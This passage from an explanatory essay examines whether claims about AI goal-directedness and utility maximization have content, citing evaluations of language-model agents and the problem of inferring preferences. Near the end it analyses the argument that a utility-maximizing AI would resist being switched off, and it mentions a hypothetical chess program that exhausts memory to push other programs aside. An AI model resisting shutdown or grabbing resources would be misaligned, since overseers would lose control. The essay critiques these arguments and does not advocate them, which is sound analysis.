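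Researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, and every model measured each block less often when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run with five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't take them. Two of its readings were 10.17 and 10.29 centimeters, with a typical error of about 1 centimeter, so they were too close to establish which block was taller. Averaging four readings of each block would have halved the typical error. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it fully goal-directed.

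The ranking of the models was fairly consistent across four main tasks, which suggests the score reflects something about the models and not just the tasks. But the method assumes models try harder on small tasks. If a model is as careless when it measures a single block as it is on a full task, Everitt and colleagues would underestimate its ability and give it too high a score. They also measure only whether a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model that learned in training to finish quickly may score low because it pursues that goal instead.

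Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examine a model's internal representations as well as its behavior. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, find its way through square grids with walls. On average, 97.3 percent of its moves were optimal on grids 7 squares wide, and 78.7 percent on grids 15 squares wide. In a version of the relabeling test, they rotated the grids, reflected them and made other changes that kept the difficulty the same, and found no statistically significant difference in performance.

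The model's goal was less stable when the grid contained a key. It always fetched the key when it needed one to open a door, but it also picked up a useless key in 17 percent of runs. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67 percent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games.

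To find out whether the model's mistakes made sense given its beliefs, they trained a small network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9 percent of the model's wrong moves would have been optimal on the reconstructed map, with 88.4 percent on grids with few walls but only 37.4 percent in mazes. For comparison, if the goal is placed in a random square of an open grid, a given move leads toward it nearly half the time, and in a maze without loops about one in four random moves is right. The reconstructed maps explain the mistakes better than chance, but the margin in mazes is small.

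Treating several squares as possible locations for the model and its goal made more of its moves count as optimal. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that the model is uncertain about where things are. But allowing more maps would also make more random moves count as optimal, so the improvement is partly automatic. It is also unclear whether the model uses the information in these maps. When the researchers replaced parts of its internal activity at the positions from which they had read the maps, changing a single layer had no effect on its moves. Changing all layers at once did, but only at the positions that described the grid or came just before the move.

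## Which added assumptions restore content, and what they cost

Some definitions of goal-directedness exclude rocks only because they leave out certain goals. The other claims also need an added assumption, either to gain content or to avoid an obvious counterexample. The table gives one such assumption for each claim.

| Claim | Tests it fails | Added assumption | What the claim then excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
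| Every agent maximizes a utility function | all five | Only the state entered has value, and no other policy does as well | all but two of 16,384 ways to behave for three steps in the two-room world |
| Choices are rational | lookup-table, and random-policy if budgets rarely cross | Budgets cross often | most random choosers |
| A system runs a given program | all five | Someone fixes the labels before the run | systems that depart from the program under those labels |
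| An ideal learning agent is Pareto optimal | rock, lookup-table, random-policy, thermostat | The gap to the best achievable value must vanish in every computable environment | rocks, coin-tossers and every agent a computer can run |
| Most goals favor gaining power | lookup-table, random-policy, thermostat, relabeling | Sensors and actions fix the states, and training spreads goals evenly over them | a population of trained systems that mostly choose the smaller set of endings |
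| Every good regulator is a model | rock, lookup-table, thermostat | The regulator must store information before it learns its task | systems with one state, and notes that omit something a task requires |
| General agents contain world models | lookup-table | The agent has no room for a table of answers | general agents that are plain tables |
| Agent-like behavior requires agent-like structure | none, but tables refute it | The system is small and succeeds in varied environments | small systems that succeed widely without planning |
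| A system has a goal | rock, lookup-table and thermostat, under the broadest definitions | The goal concerns chosen outcomes and predicts behavior better than chance | coin-tossers and, for goals about rooms, rocks |

A repair can also empty a claim of content. The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied the conjecture that a polyhedron's vertices minus its edges plus its faces always equals two. For a cube with a cubical cavity inside, the total is 16 − 24 + 12, or 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* points out that if we save the conjecture by excluding every solid that violates it, it says only that the total is two for all polyhedra for which the total is two. "Every goal-directed system maximizes a utility function" is equally empty if "goal-directed" just means that the system maximizes one.

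### Goals, tasks and labels

The most direct way to restore content to claims about utility is to restrict what goals may be about. A mild restriction excludes goals that a system can't affect. MacDermott and colleagues prove that their measure is zero for any such goal, so a rooster that crows at every sunrise doesn't count as pursuing the sunrise. Stricter restrictions allow only goals about results, which misdescribes some agents. Someone who refuses to lie even when lying would work out better has a goal about her own actions, and an AI system trained to follow rules might have one too.

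Another possible assumption is that the agent succeeds at many tasks. A rock succeeds only at tasks that require what it already does, so if two tasks require different behavior, it fails at least one. But a theorem that requires success at more tasks covers fewer systems, and the theorem of Richens and colleagues covered none of the agents they tested. Requiring only good average performance covers more agents but guarantees less about each part of the environment.

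We can also specify what a system would have done in situations that did not occur, as Chalmers does for programs, but this is hard to find out. Suppose that so far a cleaning robot has worked whenever the hall lamp was off, and the lamp has been off exactly when nobody was home. If someone goes out and leaves the lamp on, the robot's past behavior is compatible with both cleaning and waiting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) explains that several world models may fit an agent's past behavior, and together they determine a set of actions it might take in a new situation. Engineers can narrow the set by running the robot with the lamp on, but they can't try every situation.

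Fixing the labels in advance has little downside when someone designed the system and knows what its parts stand for. For a brain or a trained network, we may fix the wrong labels, which could lead us to reject a true claim. This can happen, for example, if we allow only linear maps from a network's activity to an algorithm's variables.

### How the system came about

Unlike these repairs, a premise about selection or training is a claim about causes, and it can yield predictions that the utility framework alone does not. A commenter on Shah's essay describes a chess program that learns from its wins and has no action that directly affects other programs. But if it uses up the computer's memory, the operating system may close other programs to free some. The chess program can then search further and win more often, so training could favor searches that exhaust the memory early in the game.

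This prediction depends on how the operating system handles memory and on whether training can detect the benefit. If either is different, the prediction fails, even if the program maximizes something. Anyone who relies on such a premise has to study the training, and a theorem about agents in general can't replace that work.

### Preferring simple explanations

People most often propose simplicity as the repair, perhaps because it seems to require no knowledge of the system. Shah's utility function is about as long as the policy it is built from, so we could attribute a goal only when the goal is much shorter than the behavior it explains. Xu and Rivera describe a measure by the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy that takes the complexity of the simplest policy that achieves a goal at least as well as the system's own policy, then subtracts the complexity of the goal. If the rules of chess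 take 10,000 bits, and the shortest program that plays as well as a champion in reasonable time takes a million, the difference is 990,000 bits. A rock scores about zero because its policy is short. A table of random answers also scores about zero, because no short goal singles it out.

The words "in reasonable time" are essential because, without a time limit, a very short program could play perfect chess by trying every line of play, and the champion's score would fall almost to zero. Program lengths also depend on the programming language, as AIXI's intelligence score does.

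Simplicity faces a harder problem when we don't know how well a system pursues its goals. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people choose the best action, or at least choose better actions more often. But people also make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to infer both what a person wants and how the person gets from wants to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent the latter by a planner p, which turns a reward function R into a policy. A planner and a reward fit the policy π if

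p(R) = π

An observer who knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in every state, still can't rule out any reward function, because for each one some planner would produce that policy.

Suppose a woman follows the policy "go left" in the two-room world, and a helper wants to give her as much reward as possible.

| Pair | Reward | Planner | What the helper would do |
|---|---|---|---|
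| Intended | 1 in Left, 0 in Right | seeks the most reward | keep her in Left |
| Negated | −1 in Left, 0 in Right | seeks the least reward | move her to Right |
| Indifferent | always 0 | goes left whatever the reward | anything |
| Greedy | 1 for doing what "go left" prescribes | takes the highest immediate reward | keep her doing what she does |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for doing what "go left" prescribes | takes the lowest immediate reward | stop her from doing it |

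All five pairs predict her behavior perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three degenerate.

A cautious helper can't avoid the problem. Suppose it must permanently choose her room, and each room's reward may be anything from −1 to 1. It may lose 2 compared with the best choice if it chooses Left, and may still lose 1 on average if it tosses a coin. Armstrong and Mindermann take from work on corrupted rewards the general result that, for any policy, some reward function makes the loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

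*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two hypotheses predict the same record but call for different actions, any method that uses only the record has at least a 50 percent chance of error under one of them, no matter how much data of the same kind is added.

### Are the degenerate pairs simpler?

A preference for short explanations does not reliably exclude the degenerate pairs. In any pair that fits, applying the planner to its reward gives the policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into the indifferent, greedy or anti-greedy pair. If these instructions take at most 100 bits, each degenerate pair is at most 100 bits longer than the shortest pair that fits. The negated pair is also about as long as the intended one, since it only adds two minus signs. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because in a contrived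 one the intended pair could have a one-bit name.

This doesn't yet show that simplicity favors the wrong pair. If each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, as it does for AIXI, 100 extra bits divide the weight by about 10^30. So Armstrong and Mindermann also need the intended pair to be clearly longer than the shortest one, which they argue for but leave as a conjecture.

One argument is that the intended pair has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair would have to specify how much of each price was a mistake. Judgments about what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures, and even within one person. Nobody has yet found a simple procedure for inferring what people want from their behavior.

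A critic answers that the intended pair can be complicated and still be the shortest way to produce complicated behavior. If people's behavior comes from pursuing certain wants imperfectly, the shortest program for that behavior may contain those wants. The degenerate pairs have to include a program for the behavior, so they would then be slightly longer than the intended pair. The critic also thinks the argument proves too much, because it would apply to physics. An empty initial state and a law that lists everything that ever happens would explain every event, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding laws.

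Armstrong replied that the intended pair contains information that the behavior doesn't. Under the intended pair, paying more for better chocolate is sensible, and paying more because of one's social security number is a bias. Under the degenerate pairs, either no action or every action is a mistake, so they don't need this information. The critic thinks this begs the question, since the shortest program for the behavior might already contain that information. Neither side can settle the matter by calculation, because no general method can find the shortest program for any given behavior.

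The negated pair is a problem even if the critic is right. An engineer can describe the woman who goes left as maximizing comfort or as minimizing discomfort. Both descriptions are about equally long and make the same predictions, so neither her behavior nor simplicity determines which quantity a helper should increase. MacDermott and colleagues face the same ambiguity, because their measure gives the same score to a system that always defeats a goal and a system that always achieves it. They suggest making the score negative for systems that do worse than chance, but this helps only if we already know which goal to test for.

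Other kinds of simplicity don't avoid the difficulty. Counting running time doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, which ignores its reward and so runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complicated excludes all three degenerate pairs, but one could get around this requirement by using the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest.

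### Assumptions about how people choose

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about each other's wants, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

Looking inside the system replaces some of these assumptions with assumptions about what its internal states stand for. Suppose Alice has a strong poker hand, her opponent Bob bets confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and expect to win because her cards are strong. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and expect to lose because he seems confident. Her action is the same in both cases, but the rewards are opposite. If she were a program, we could read which estimate she used, as long as the variable named "probability of winning" really stood for that. For a human Alice, we would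 have to find out what her brain states stand for. Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether even a perfect model of a brain would help without a rule for extracting beliefs, preferences and biases from it.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. In their example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who blames short-sightedness might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so the student can write it again.

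To get around the impossibility result, "On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" assumes that people plan in the same way in similar tasks, which it calls a strong assumption. That assumption still permits the negated pair, so the paper also assumes either that people are close to optimal or that the observer knows the rewards in some of the tasks. In tests on simulated agents, learning the planner sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong one, but using a neural network as the planner introduced errors that far outweighed this benefit.

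*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that if we know exactly how rewards lead to choices, we can infer an agent's rewards up to a constant by observing it in two environments that respond differently enough to its actions. But Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that under the standard models of choice, any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. The discount factor is the weight of each step relative to the one before.

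Suppose, for example, that a borrower values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. Borrowing 900,000 dollars now and repaying a million next year is worth nothing to her, so she takes the loan only because it comes with a free toaster. An observer who thinks she values next year's dollar at 91 cents calculates that the loan costs her 10,000 dollars and concludes that the toaster must be worth at least that much to her.

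### Frameworks that exclude nothing

A framework can be useful even if nothing could refute it. Shah regards the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a way to describe an agent's choices compactly. How much space this saves depends on which policies we exclude. A system in the two-room world faces 14 situations in its first three steps, so recording its policy takes 14 bits. If the policy must be the only optimal one for some reward that depends only on the room entered, just two policies remain, and one bit is enough. If utility may depend on the whole history, we need all 14 bits again.

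Even a framework that permits everything can shorten descriptions on average, if it gives short descriptions to the behavior we meet most often, as Morse code gives short codes to common letters. For example, "wants to be in Left" is a short way to describe a system that returns to Left whenever something moves it. Utility functions are useful for describing animals and companies partly because many of these pursue results we can name briefly. The saving depends on this fact about animals and companies, and the same language would save nothing in a world of randomly generated policies.

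Lakatos offers another defense. He thought scientists work within research programs, each with a "hard core" of principles they don't give up when a prediction fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the hard core often has no observable consequences by itself. An astronomer can't predict what will appear in the night sky from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation without adding the positions, masses and velocities of the planets. When Mercury's orbit didn't fit the predictions, astronomers kept Newton's laws for decades and looked for another explanation. Lakatos thought they were right, although Einstein's theory eventually replaced Newton's.

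Lakatos judges a theory by whether successive additions to it make new predictions and whether some of these come true. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory and part of a comet's path to predict the comet's return, and it reappeared in 1758, about 76 years after he had observed it. Lakatos contrasts this with Marxism, whose followers, in his view, explained each failed prediction after the event. By this standard, an empty core is no objection to a theory of agents, but the theory's defenders should be able to name a surprising prediction that it helped them make and show that the prediction came true.

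Anyone who adds a premise to get a prediction has to credit the prediction to the right part of the theory. We can check this by keeping the framework and changing the added premise. Suppose someone argues that an AI system will resist being switched off because it maximizes a utility function. If the function gives the highest value to histories in which the system lets people switch it off, the prediction reverses. The original prediction therefore came from an unstated premise about what the system values. The argument may still be right, but its support has to come from evidence for that premise, such as evidence about what training produces.

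In the Spanish household data, utility maximization alone barely did better than random choice, while a more specific theory that added a tobacco habit did clearly better. Citing the second result as evidence that households maximize utility would credit the general framework for what the more specific assumptions achieved.
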